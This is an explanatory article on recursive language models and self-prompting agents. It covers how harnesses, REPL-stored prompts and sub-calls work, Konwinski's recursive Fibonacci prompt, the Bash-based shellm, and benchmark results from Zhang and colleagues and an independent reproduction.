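# Recursive language models and agents that prompt themselves

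## How a language model is run, and two ways to make it recursive

A recursive language model (RLM) is a language model run inside a program that stores the user's prompt as data. The model can write code to work on that data, and the code can call the model again. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed this design to handle prompts far longer than a model can read at once. Some agents built on it also keep one continuous record of their thoughts and start their next step without waiting for a person. Laude's *headlong a microharness for persistent agents* describes the core of one such agent, Headlong, as an infinite loop in which a model chooses the next thought given the past ones.

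Both designs are easier to understand once you know what a language model does on its own, which is less than it appears to do in a chat window.

### One call

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the whole sequence to the network. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that means "stop". The whole process, from input text to output text, is one model call. The weights (the billions of numbers set by training) don't change during a call, and nothing carries over in the model from one call to the next.

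All continuity between calls comes from the program around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness selects the text that goes into each call. When a chatbot appears to remember a name from ten minutes earlier, the harness has saved the message containing the name and pasted it into the new input. The text the model receives in one call is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

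*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the details for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a list of messages, each with one of four roles, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Roughly, a system message comes from the company that serves the model, a developer message from whoever built the application, a user message from the person, and an assistant message from the model. But the roles are only labels, and the server joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens before the model reads them. A user message also doesn't always come from the person, since Codex inserts one before the person's first message to give the current folder and the type of command line.

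Suppose a person asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model cannot open files, so it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a command and its arguments. Here, the command prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the tool call and its output to the list, and calls the model again with the full list. The model may respond with another tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of them. When the model writes an ordinary message instead, Codex shows it to the person and waits. This cycle is called the agent loop, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop.

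If the person then objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed, Codex sends the entire history again with the objection at the end. The total text sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's servers reduce the computation by caching results for any unchanged beginning of the input, but the cache gives the model no information beyond the current input.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary output tokens, and later tokens in the same call build on it. Whether the next call includes it depends on the harness. Codex receives the reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block, and sends both back with the next request. The reasoning therefore carries over, but the user can read only the summary.

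In this arrangement, the person's messages, the tool outputs and the model's reasoning all share a single sequence of text. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Stream LLMs* that an agent therefore cannot act while it reads.

### When the text gets too long

A history that only grows will eventually exceed the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command, the harness asked the model to summarize the conversation, and the summary became the new input. Codex now compacts automatically when the token count passes a threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a summary and the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later. The model can't detect the omission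 in the next call unless the harness kept the original text somewhere.

A model's output often gets worse well before its context window is full. Engineers call this context rot, a name that spread with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models. (Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has some commercial interest in short contexts.) *Context Rot* kept the question and the sentence that answers it fixed, and varied only the amount of surrounding text. In one test, models had to search a collection of essays for the best writing advice from a college classmate. Performance fell as the amount of text grew, and it fell faster when the answer was less similar to the question. Adding one similar but wrong answer, such as advice from a college professor, lowered performance further.

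*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that length itself is mostly not to blame when a language model fails to look something up in a long input. The test places one statement, such as the secret code of the river, among either neutral filler or statements of the same form. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. With competing statements, its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the same key a different value, such as a second secret code for the same river.

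These two results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu's query repeats the wording of the hidden statement almost exactly, which is also the easy case in Chroma's data, and Liu's main experiments cover only one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. The finding still matters for agents that keep long records, because those records accumulate conflicting information, such as an old version of a file next to the new one or a plan the agent has since dropped. For agent memory, Liu advises resolving conflicting statements before they reach the model and worrying less about length.

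*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that leading commercial models of mid-2026 scored close to the maximum on recall tests at 512,000 tokens, which only require looking up something in the text. The same models did much worse at state tracking, where they have to apply a long series of changes to work out an answer the text never states. In one task, balls sit under cups, the text lists many swaps, and the model has to say where the balls end up. On this and two similar tasks, the commercial models often did no better than naive guessing strategies. Yen and colleagues had told the models not to rely on code, which is fair for measuring the network itself, but a harness that runs code could track the swaps with a few lines of Python.

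*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search (2026)* reports that four flagship models, working as search agents, stopped searching or gave uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full, even on easy questions.

### Two kinds of recursion

"Recursive" means two different things in this field, and the difference matters for nearly everything that follows.

In self-fed recursion, a model's output becomes its own next input. Token-by-token generation is the smallest-scale example, because each new token is added to the text the model uses to generate the next one. An agent loop also feeds the model's output back to it, along with tool outputs. In compaction, the model writes a summary and then continues from it. However long self-fed recursion runs, the model is always adding to the end of a single sequence of text.

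In call-and-return recursion, a model gives part of a problem to another call of the same model and uses the answer. The calls form a tree, and each call has its own context and returns only its result to the caller. Anthropic describes a mild form in which a lead agent delegates to sub-agents, each of which may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

A recursive language model (RLM) uses call-and-return recursion, and an agent that keeps producing its own next thought uses self-fed recursion. Headlong uses both kinds, because the tool that runs its model calls is a small RLM.

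Self-fed and call-and-return recursion both pass text between steps or calls, whereas a looped network passes its internal activations through the same layers several times within a single call. Neither kind of recursion changes the model's weights, unlike the self-editing models studied in work such as *Self-WSP* (2026). Both kinds end in an answer or an action rather than a new model, so they also differ from recursive self-improvement in the sense of AI systems that help build their successors. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes that process as a model improving the training pipeline and deployment system behind the next model.

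The last distinction is less clear than the others. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any loop in which a system turns its experience into lasting updates to its components, which include prompts, memory and harness code as well as weights. By that definition, an agent that rewrites its own stored instructions in response to experience would qualify.

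### A prompt that returns itself

The clearest example of self-fed recursion is also one of the oldest with modern models. In early 2023 Andy Konwinski, posting on GitHub as andyk (2023), wrote a recursive function in English for a language model to run. In a one-paragraph prompt, he tells the model that it is a recursive function, lists four variables with their values, and instructs it to "output this paragraph but with updated variables" for the next step of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

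If the model does its job, the output is the same paragraph with new numbers, and that output is a valid prompt. The correct values run like this:

| Text | FIB_INDEX | MINUS_TWO | MINUS_ONE | CURR_VALUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Response 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Response 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

At each step the old MINUS_ONE moves into MINUS_TWO, the old CURR_VALUE moves into MINUS_ONE, and the new CURR_VALUE is their sum. The model's only input is the latest paragraph, which is enough because it contains the whole state of the computation.

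The harness was a Python function of about ten lines. It checked whether the text began with the words "You are a recursive function". If so, it sent the text to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, and then called itself on the output. Otherwise, it stopped. After the first call, the text being checked was the model's own output, so that output determined whether there was another round. andyk's *Recursive LLM prompts* also gives instructions for doing the harness's job by hand, by pasting each output back into OpenAI's web page.

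The run went wrong at response 16, where the model gave the eighteenth Fibonacci number as 2,504 instead of 987 + 1,597 = 2,584. Konwinski's explanation was that the model had memorized the sequence imperfectly from its training data and was reciting it. To check, he asked for the whole sequence in a single call and found errors there too. He also saw runs in which correct numbers followed a wrong one, which supports his explanation. If the model had been adding the variables it was given, it would have added 1,597 and 2,504 to get 4,101 instead of the correct 4,181, and every later number would have been wrong too.

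This complicates the experiment, because the paragraph was supposed to be the program's entire state, but the model was also drawing on its training data. Here that happened to repair mistakes. In a computation that the training data did not contain, the next step would build on any error in the paragraph, since the harness kept no earlier copy to compare against and did no arithmetic of its own.

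*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (January 2023) describes the same sort of loop, but keeps the next prompt in a named slot of an external memory. Each cycle feeds the text in that slot to the model, and a step can change what happens next by putting a different prompt there. The memory also stores the variables, so the model does not have to copy all of them correctly each cycle.

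### Why factorial needed a stack

Konwinski compared the Fibonacci prompt to tail recursion in programming. A function is tail-recursive when calling itself is the last thing it does. The outer call has no work left after the inner call finishes, so the outer call can be discarded. The computation is therefore equivalent to an ordinary loop, and one paragraph, overwritten each time, can hold its state.

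With the usual definition of factorial, by contrast, a function computes 11! by multiplying 11 by 10!. It has to store the 11 until it has computed 10!, store the 10 until it has computed 9!, and so on down to the base case, 1. It then multiplies the stored numbers in reverse order. Computers keep this unfinished work on a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed.

Konwinski's harness had no stack, so he tried to write one into the prompt. It half worked. The model successively pushed the waiting numbers onto the list in its paragraph, but when it reached the base case and should have started taking numbers off again, it failed. He reported that he was still trying to fix it and did not give a cause. A plausible one is that the way down repeats a single kind of edit, while the turn at the bottom requires the model to notice that a different rule now applies, and to follow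 it while copying out the whole list without a slip. (Factorial can also be written as a loop with a running product, which would have turned it back into tail recursion. The stack was the point of the exercise.)

All this is now out of date, since a 2026 model can work out 11! in one call or write a line of code that does. But call-and-return recursion applies the obvious fix of moving the stack out of the prompt and into the harness.

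Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, give a minimal version. The model may end its output in one of two ways: with a call, which contains a question, or with a return, which contains an answer. The harness keeps a stack of contexts and shows the model only the top one. For 3! a run could go like this:

1. The root context asks for 3!. The model writes "3 times" and calls with the question "2!".
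2. The harness sets the root context aside and opens a new one that holds only "2!". The model writes "2 times" and calls with "1!".
3. A third context holds only "1!". The model returns 1.
4. The harness deletes the third context and appends the 1 to the second, which now reads "2 times 1". The model returns 2.
5. The harness deletes the second context and appends the 2 to the root, which now reads "3 times 2". The model returns 6, and the run ends.

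Each call receives a small problem and, later, an answer, but never handles the list of waiting numbers. If the model outputs text *y* followed by a call with question *q*, the context becomes *y* followed by *f*(*q*), where *f* is the whole recursive procedure. In Konwinski's loop, by contrast, the new text replaced the old text.

Because of this isolation, a sub-call in the basic version receives only the question its parent wrote, not the original request. The parent then gets the answer back without the text of the question it wrote. Yang and colleagues define variants that fix either problem, by putting the original prompt in front of every sub-call or by leaving the question in the parent's context.

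They also prove that the stack adds computational power. Let *S* be the maximum length of any single context, which must be at least the length of the input. With calls and returns, a recursive model can solve any problem that a conventional computer solves in a number of steps exponential in *S*. A system that keeps to a single context can only solve problems that need memory on the order of *S*, even if it summarizes. The theorem covers what a suitably constructed network could do with no limit on the number of calls, and the nesting may have to go exponentially deep. It doesn't establish what any particular trained model can do.

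*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain (2026)* uses "recursive language model" for this stack of contexts, while Zhang and colleagues use it for a system in which the model writes code.

The code matters because the model needs a way to access parts of the input without reading all of it, and the stack doesn't provide one. Yang and colleagues note that recursion does not make a context shorter than the text a call has to read. If the answer is somewhere in ten million tokens and the root model must read them all before it can split up the work, calls and returns don't help.

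A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, is an interactive programming session in which someone enters a piece of code and the program runs it, updates its variables, prints the output, and waits for the next piece. Unlike a model call, which keeps nothing, a REPL keeps every variable until the session closes. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had a model enter the code and let one REPL open another for a subtask. The child REPL shared no variables with its parent, but received explicit arguments and returned a value. Other harnesses have since used persistent REPLs. In *Recursa* (2026), for instance, the model acts by writing Python, and sub-agents are functions that its code can call. Zhang and colleagues contributed the idea of storing the user's prompt itself as a variable in the session, so that the root model can measure it, search it, and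 pass slices of it to sub-calls without having the whole text in its context.

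## The prompt as a variable: how a recursive language model works

Alex Zhang first described the recursive language model (RLM) in a blog post in October 2025, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that now works on the idea. The paper with Kraska and Khattab followed in December, and its latest version is from May 2026. A person uses an RLM like any other language model, by sending it a string of text and getting a string back.

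### The loop

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is about ten lines long. A prompt *P* might contain a question and a few thousand documents, ten million tokens in total.

1. The harness opens a Python REPL and stores *P* there as a variable.
2. The harness adds a function to the session. Given some text, the function calls a model on that text and returns the reply.
3. The harness starts a history for the root model. At first the history contains only a description of the session: how long *P* is, how it begins, and how to get at the rest.
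4. The harness calls the root model on this history, and the root model writes code.
5. The REPL runs the code, which may change variables, make sub-calls through the function, and print text.
6. The harness adds the code to the history, along with a short report of the printed text, such as its length and its opening.
7. If the code has set a variable named Final, the harness returns the value of that variable to the person and the run ends. Otherwise the harness calls the root model again on the longer history.

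The description of *P* and the report of the printed text have a fixed maximum size, however long the text is. If the root model's code prints all ten million tokens, the root model gets back only the beginning of the text and its length. Zhang and colleagues consider this limit essential because it forces the model to keep long text in variables and read it through sub-calls.

The root model can pass on text that it has never read. In an example from the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the root model), the code takes the first 10,000 characters of the stored text and names that slice `chunk`. It then writes a question that ends in `{chunk}`. Python replaces `{chunk}` with the slice itself before the question goes to a sub-call, so the sub-call reads the full slice while the root model only has to write its name. Zhang and colleagues call such a name a symbolic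 handle.

The same system prompt gives GPT-5 a limit of around 500,000 characters per sub-call. At four characters per token, *P* is 40 million characters long, so a loop of 80 sub-calls would read all of it in one turn of the root model.

Zhang and colleagues used the same system prompt for every task, with small changes for each model. The prompt recommends looking at the text, choosing a way to split it, asking a sub-call about each piece, and giving the collected answers to one more sub-call. Its worked examples include a book read section by section and a document split at its headings. So a root model that splits a text into chunks and loops over them is partly following the prompt's suggestion.

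The standard setup is also slightly less recursive than its name suggests. At a recursion depth of one, a sub-call is an ordinary model call with no REPL of its own. In the main GPT-5 experiments, the sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the model wasn't strictly calling itself. For greater depths, Zhang and colleagues provide another function, `rlm_query`, which takes a text and a question and starts a complete new RLM with its own session. At the maximum depth, `rlm_query` makes an ordinary model call instead.

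### A run on 1,000 documents

In one run that Zhang and colleagues published, GPT-5 had to answer a question using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who won the beauty pageant in the year of the festival's thirteenth anniversary. It didn't name the town or the stew.

The root model's first piece of code searched every document for a list of keywords and printed a few hundred characters around each match. Some keywords, such as "beauty pageant", came from the question, so the root model evidently had the question in its context and only the documents stayed outside. Other keywords, such as "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew) and "bagoong" (the fermented fish paste that seasons it), appear nowhere in the question. The model had learned these words in training.

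One match looked promising, so the root model passed the document containing it to a sub-call, which named a likely winner. The root model then made two more sub-calls. One reread the document and confirmed the year, the anniversary and the winner's full name, and the other removed her middle name. The root model returned the correct answer, "Maria Dalmacio". The run cost about eight cents.

The root model's context held only snippets and a few short replies, and the sub-calls read just one of the 1,000 documents. This made the run cheap, but finding the article depended on the model's choice of keywords. If the article had used different words, the root model would have needed another search or a loop of sub-calls over the whole collection. Storing the prompt as a variable gives the model access to all of the text, but the model still has to choose which parts to read.

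### How the contrast case differs

Zhang and colleagues describe a second algorithm, which they consider deceptively similar but much weaker. Like many agents from 2025, it can run code, search external data and make sub-calls.

The contrasting harness puts *P* directly into the model's context, so a prompt longer than the context window doesn't fit. When the history gets too long, the harness compacts it. A search tool doesn't help, because it searches other data while *P* still takes up the window.

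In the contrast case, the model writes out its final answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the model's output limit. An RLM can instead assemble the answer in a variable and return the variable. In another published run, Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba, had to list all pairs of users who had both asked certain kinds of question. It found 131 such users, which makes 8,515 pairs. A model would need roughly 70,000 tokens to write them all out, but a short Python loop produced the list in two milliseconds.

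That run still failed, and the algorithm doesn't show why. In the algorithm, a run ends when code sets the variable Final, but in these experiments the root model ended a run by writing a tag in its ordinary output, either FINAL around an answer that it typed out or FINAL_VAR around the name of a variable. Qwen3-Coder had its list ready and tried to return it with FINAL_VAR, but the attempt failed. It then rebuilt the list several times with new sub-calls. When the harness finally prompted the root model for an answer, it typed one out itself, and that answer was wrong.

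Zhang and colleagues list the tags that mark a final answer, FINAL and FINAL_VAR, among the things that did not work well. Models sometimes submitted a plan as their final answer. When the team collected Qwen3-Coder's runs to train a smaller model, they found that Qwen3-Coder had misused FINAL in 16% of turns and FINAL_VAR in 13%, and they wrote a script to repair the common mistakes. The FINAL tag also reintroduces one of the flaws of the contrast case, since the root model can type out an answer when a better one is stored in a variable.

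Zhang and colleagues consider the handling of sub-calls perhaps the most important difference. In the contrast case, the model can run code and make sub-calls, but its code can't make them, so the model has to write out each request individually. In an RLM, the function for sub-calls is available inside the REPL, so the model can put it in a loop.

### Half a million comparisons

Suppose that *P* contains 1,000 witness statements, and a person wants to find every pair that contradict each other. Each of the 1,000 statements has 999 possible partners, and the order within a pair doesn't matter, so there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If a model had to write a request for each pair, at 50 tokens per request, it would write about 25 million tokens. GPT-5's context window, at 272,000 tokens, is about 90 times too small for that. In an RLM, the root model could write this:

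```
for i in range(1000):
    for j in range(i + 1, 1000):
        reply = llm_query("Do these contradict each other? Answer yes or no.\n"
                          + statements[i] + "\n" + statements[j])
        if reply.strip().lower() == "yes":
            found.append((i, j))
```

Runkle (2026), in *How to Use RLMs in Deep Agents*, argues that code also guarantees coverage, because a loop over batches reaches every batch, whereas a model keeping track by itself may skip some. (Runkle writes for LangChain, whose agent harness Deep Agents has this feature.) But the guarantee depends on the code being correct. In one task that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-Coder had to say which of two categories was more common among 3,182 questions, and was told not to estimate. One of the loops it wrote stopped after the first 1,000 questions.

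The root model's own history keeps growing. If each turn adds at most *c* tokens and the context window holds *K* tokens, the root model gets at most *K*/*c* turns. With a window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per turn, that makes 136 turns, or slightly fewer because the system prompt also uses part of the window. Each turn can start any number of sub-calls, so the limit restricts how often the root model can look at results and change its plan, but hardly restricts how much text the whole run can read. If every sub-call took its own turn, 136 turns would allow at most 136 sub-calls before compaction begins.

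Zhang and colleagues don't consider the limit fundamental, because a harness could move the root model's history into a variable too. They would usually want to cap the number of turns anyway.

The harness in these experiments waited for each sub-call to finish before it started the next, so at one second per sub-call, the loop above would take nearly six days to get through its 499,500 sub-calls. The root model could make far fewer sub-calls by sending larger batches. For example, it could divide the statements into 20 groups of 50 and have each sub-call look for contradictions among the 100 statements in two groups. There are 190 ways to choose two groups out of 20, so 190 sub-calls would cover every pair of statements. But each sub-call would have to consider 4,950 pairs in one context, and models start to miss things when the input is that crowded. The root model has to decide how much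 work each sub-call can handle before it has seen most of the text.

Some tasks about pairs need far fewer sub-calls than they seem to. In the run that produced 8,515 pairs, Qwen3-Coder used sub-calls to label about 800 lines in batches of 100, which takes eight sub-calls. It then used plain Python to find the users who qualified and pair them up. This works because whether a user qualifies depends only on that user's own questions. It wouldn't work for finding contradictions between statements, because a model has to read both statements together.

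Models differ widely in how many sub-calls they make. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-5 make on the order of ten for a single simple task, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. They had to warn Qwen3-Coder in its system prompt that sub-calls are expensive and advise it to send five lines at a time, which would turn 1,000 calls into 200.

### Is this only sub-agents under a new name?

*RLM Implementations vs llm-do*, which compares two small open-source RLMs with an agent framework called llm-do, grants that the parts of an RLM work better in combination, but argues that none of them are new. Agent frameworks had long allowed one agent to call another from inside a tool, so a developer could have built an RLM with PydanticAI, a Python framework for agents, before RLMs had a name.

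According to the comparison, an agent also doesn't need the REPL, because it can use the shell instead and store results in files rather than Python variables. An agent on the command line can start several sub-agents, have each write its result to a file, and combine the files with a shell command. The parent agent then needs to read only the combined result.

Zhang and colleagues reply to this sort of objection in the paper. Earlier systems that let a model delegate to copies of itself make the model write out each sub-call, so its output length limits how much it can delegate. Coding and search agents can fetch pieces of outside data, but those pieces fill their context until the agents break down. *RLM Implementations vs llm-do* also reports a reply from Khattab, who argues that delegation to a sub-agent is opaque because the parent gets back a result but no information about how the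 sub-agent divided the work. The root model of an RLM, in contrast, writes the whole division of labor as a program and can reason about it.

The argument from output length is right about sub-agents that a model calls one at a time, because no model is going to write half a million tool calls. The argument from opacity is weaker, because the root model of an RLM doesn't have access to the reasoning inside its sub-calls either. It has the prompts it wrote for them, but a parent agent also has the tasks it gave to its sub-agents. The parent may lack a sub-agent's standing instructions, but a harness could add those to the parent's context.

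In *RLM, recursion, or just a pause mechanism for Agents?*, Alberduris points out that Claude Code's built-in sub-agents can't start sub-agents of their own, so the many add-ons that claim to bring RLMs to Claude Code by wrapping those sub-agents don't really add recursion. But Claude Code can already recurse through the command line. Running `claude -p` with a prompt starts a full copy of Claude Code, which can run the same command again.

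That command can run in a shell loop over a folder of text files, with each copy's output sent to another file. Code then launches the sub-calls, the results stay out of the parent's context, and the final answer can be a file of any length. The only remaining difference from an RLM is that the person's message still goes directly into the agent's context. This difference hardly matters if the long text is already in a file.

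An experiment in the May 2026 version of the paper supports this. Claude Code scored zero on the task with the largest inputs, which didn't fit in its context window, but got 84% once Zhang and colleagues moved the text outside its context. So the paper's case against coding agents applies largely to putting the long text in their context. Claude Code still did badly on the task about pairs of users. One plausible reason is that an agent may be able to start hundreds of copies of itself but have no instruction that makes this likely, whereas the RLM's system prompt urges the root model to use sub-calls as much as possible.

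On balance, the objection is wrong about ordinary sub-agents but close to right about coding agents with a shell. An RLM mostly makes the default what those agents could already do, since its harness always stores the prompt outside the context and always provides a function for sub-calls. For example, the coding agent Pi already had a Bash session, and its recursive version, *ypi*, adds just one function, which lets it call itself.

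Coding agents have since moved toward the same design. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a Claude Code feature in which Claude writes a JavaScript program that runs many sub-agents. According to *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, the program holds the loop and the intermediate results, and only the final answer enters Claude's context. The largest example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the translation of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked on it in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code.

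LangChain's version also uses JavaScript. Runkle suggests that "recursive agents" may be a better name for it, because the code starts sub-agents with their own tools rather than making plain model calls, and the harness doesn't load the entire prompt as a variable. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent*, by contrast, is a coding harness designed around the RLM from the start, and Zhang is one of its authors.

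### The same loop in Bash

Laude's *Headlong* (2026) describes `shellm`, a version of the RLM that uses Bash instead of a Python REPL. `shellm` calls a model through a small program named `llm`, and the model replies with reasoning, a Bash script, or both. `shellm` runs the script immediately and calls the model again with the output. The run ends when a script sets an environment variable called FINAL, or when a reply contains no script. (An environment variable is a named value that the shell keeps and passes to the programs it starts.) A script makes a sub-call by running `shellm` again.

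Bash can do all of this, since files can hold long text and shell loops can start sub-calls. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, however, `shellm` is a looser kind of RLM because some of the input goes directly into the model's context. Another program builds that context from the agent's trajectory and includes the most recent entries word for word. The complete trajectory stays on disk, where the model's scripts can search it. According to the README of *Headlong*, a sub-agent can also read the trajectories of the agents above it, whereas a sub-call in Zhang and colleagues' system receives only the text that the code passes to it.

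Bash also lets the model's code do more. In the two small RLMs that *RLM Implementations vs llm-do* examines, the code is meant only to read data and compute an answer, although one of them doesn't strictly prevent the code from opening files. A `shellm` script can change files, install software or send messages, because Bash is the agent's only tool. This makes `shellm` both an RLM and a general-purpose agent.

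In practice, the recursive part has seen little use. Laude runs a Headlong agent named Audel, which tried to give subproblems to further runs of `shellm` on its first night. Most of these experiments failed because `shellm` killed any command that printed nothing for 30 seconds, and a sub-run prints nothing while its model is thinking. Audel's trajectory gained 64 results from sub-runs in the first two days, but only 12 in the next twelve days. Laude has since reworked the time limit.

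## What recursion has been shown to gain and cost

Most of the evidence for recursive language models comes from the paper that introduced them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the amount of text a model can handle depends on the task, so they chose tasks in which the amount of work required grows at different rates as the input gets longer.

In S-NIAH (a single needle in a haystack), the task is to find one phrase or number in unrelated text, so the number of things to find stays the same however long the text is. In OOLONG, the input is a long list of trivia questions. The task is to classify each question by the kind of answer it calls for, such as a place or a number, and then compare how common the kinds are. The answer depends on nearly every line, so the work grows in proportion to the length. OOLONG-Pairs uses similar lists, but the task is to find every pair of users whose questions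 meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the length.

Two other tasks are closer to everyday work. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions whose answers combine facts from several documents in a set of 1,000, which totals between 6 and 11 million tokens. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens.

In the main runs, GPT-5 was the root model and GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. The table compares these runs with GPT-5 alone and with three other agents. The compaction agent reads the input piece by piece and summarizes whenever its context fills up. CodeAct can run code and make sub-calls, but gets the whole prompt in its context. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, received the text as a file. Scores are out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where Zhang and colleagues give one. The results come from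 the May 2026 version of the paper, though the models date from 2025.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
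| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On OOLONG, an RLM of depth one raised GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 56.0 at about three times the cost. The test used only 50 tasks, so 12 points equal six tasks, which isn't much evidence by itself. But Qwen3-Coder also gained 12 points, from 36.0 to 48.0.

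The jump on OOLONG-Pairs, from 0.1 to 58.0, is much too large to be luck, even with only 20 tasks, but it probably exaggerates how badly GPT-5 reasons about pairs. The score is F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong pairs, and a correct answer can contain thousands of pairs. GPT-5 alone has to write out every pair, while an RLM can build the list in a variable.

Costs also varied widely between runs. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs continued for a long time without finding an answer, which raised the average. On OOLONG at depth two, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25.

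Recursion may not help with short inputs. When Zhang and colleagues varied input length from about 8,000 to a million tokens, the RLM consistently outperformed GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

### The stored prompt and the sub-calls

In the depth-zero runs, the root model can search and slice the stored prompt with code but can't call a model on it. These runs help separate the effect of storing the prompt from the effect of the sub-calls.

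On BrowseComp-Plus, with the prompt stored outside the context window, the RLM scored 88.0 without sub-calls and 91.3 with them. The difference is five questions out of 150, and the runs without sub-calls cost less than half as much. OpenCode scored 0.0 with the documents in its context and 94.0 with them in a file, only three questions ahead of the best RLM in the table. When the input is too long for the context window, most of the gain seems to come from storing it outside the window.

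OOLONG's prompts, by contrast, fit in GPT-5's window. Moving the prompt out of the context without allowing sub-calls lowered GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 36.0. The task requires judging whether a question like "What is a tonne?" calls for a number or a description, which a line of Python can't do. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder fall back on keywords when it had no sub-calls. Using sub-calls for these judgments raised GPT-5's score by 20 points.

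On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 benefited from both storing the prompt in a variable and making sub-calls. It scored 43.9 with code and the stored prompt alone, and sub-calls added another 14 points. CodeAct could also make sub-calls from code, but its prompt was in the model's context, and it scored only 28.4.

Sub-calls are worth their cost when a task needs a judgment about almost every line. On other tasks they can lower scores. Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on CodeQA without sub-calls and 56.0 with them, at five times the cost.

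### How deep should it go?

GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs kept rising with recursion depth, from 58.0 at depth one to 76.0 at depth three, and the cost hardly changed. Extra depth made little difference on the other tasks.

Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 at depth one to 26.0 at depth two, and was 32.0 at depth three. Both deeper scores are below the 36.0 it scored with no harness. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes code that fails to run, and at greater depths the sub-calls write code too, so a run can fail in more places. Syntax errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same model improved on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 at depth one to 68.0 at depth two.

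*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026), an independent reproduction, reported less favorable results. It tested two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, running each once on 20 tasks per condition.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
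| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the needle by itself, 89.3 seconds at recursion depth one and 344.5 seconds at depth two. In one depth-two run, the question was about the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, and DeepSeek returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Those are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training and which had nothing to do with the text.

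Wang treats DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 on OOLONG as a big success for recursion, but according to an appendix, DeepSeek had found the answers and scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about whether recursion helped DeepSeek reason. Formatting also accounts for some of recursion's failures, since Kimi K2 sometimes returned a Python print statement as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues had found the same weakness in the FINAL tags.

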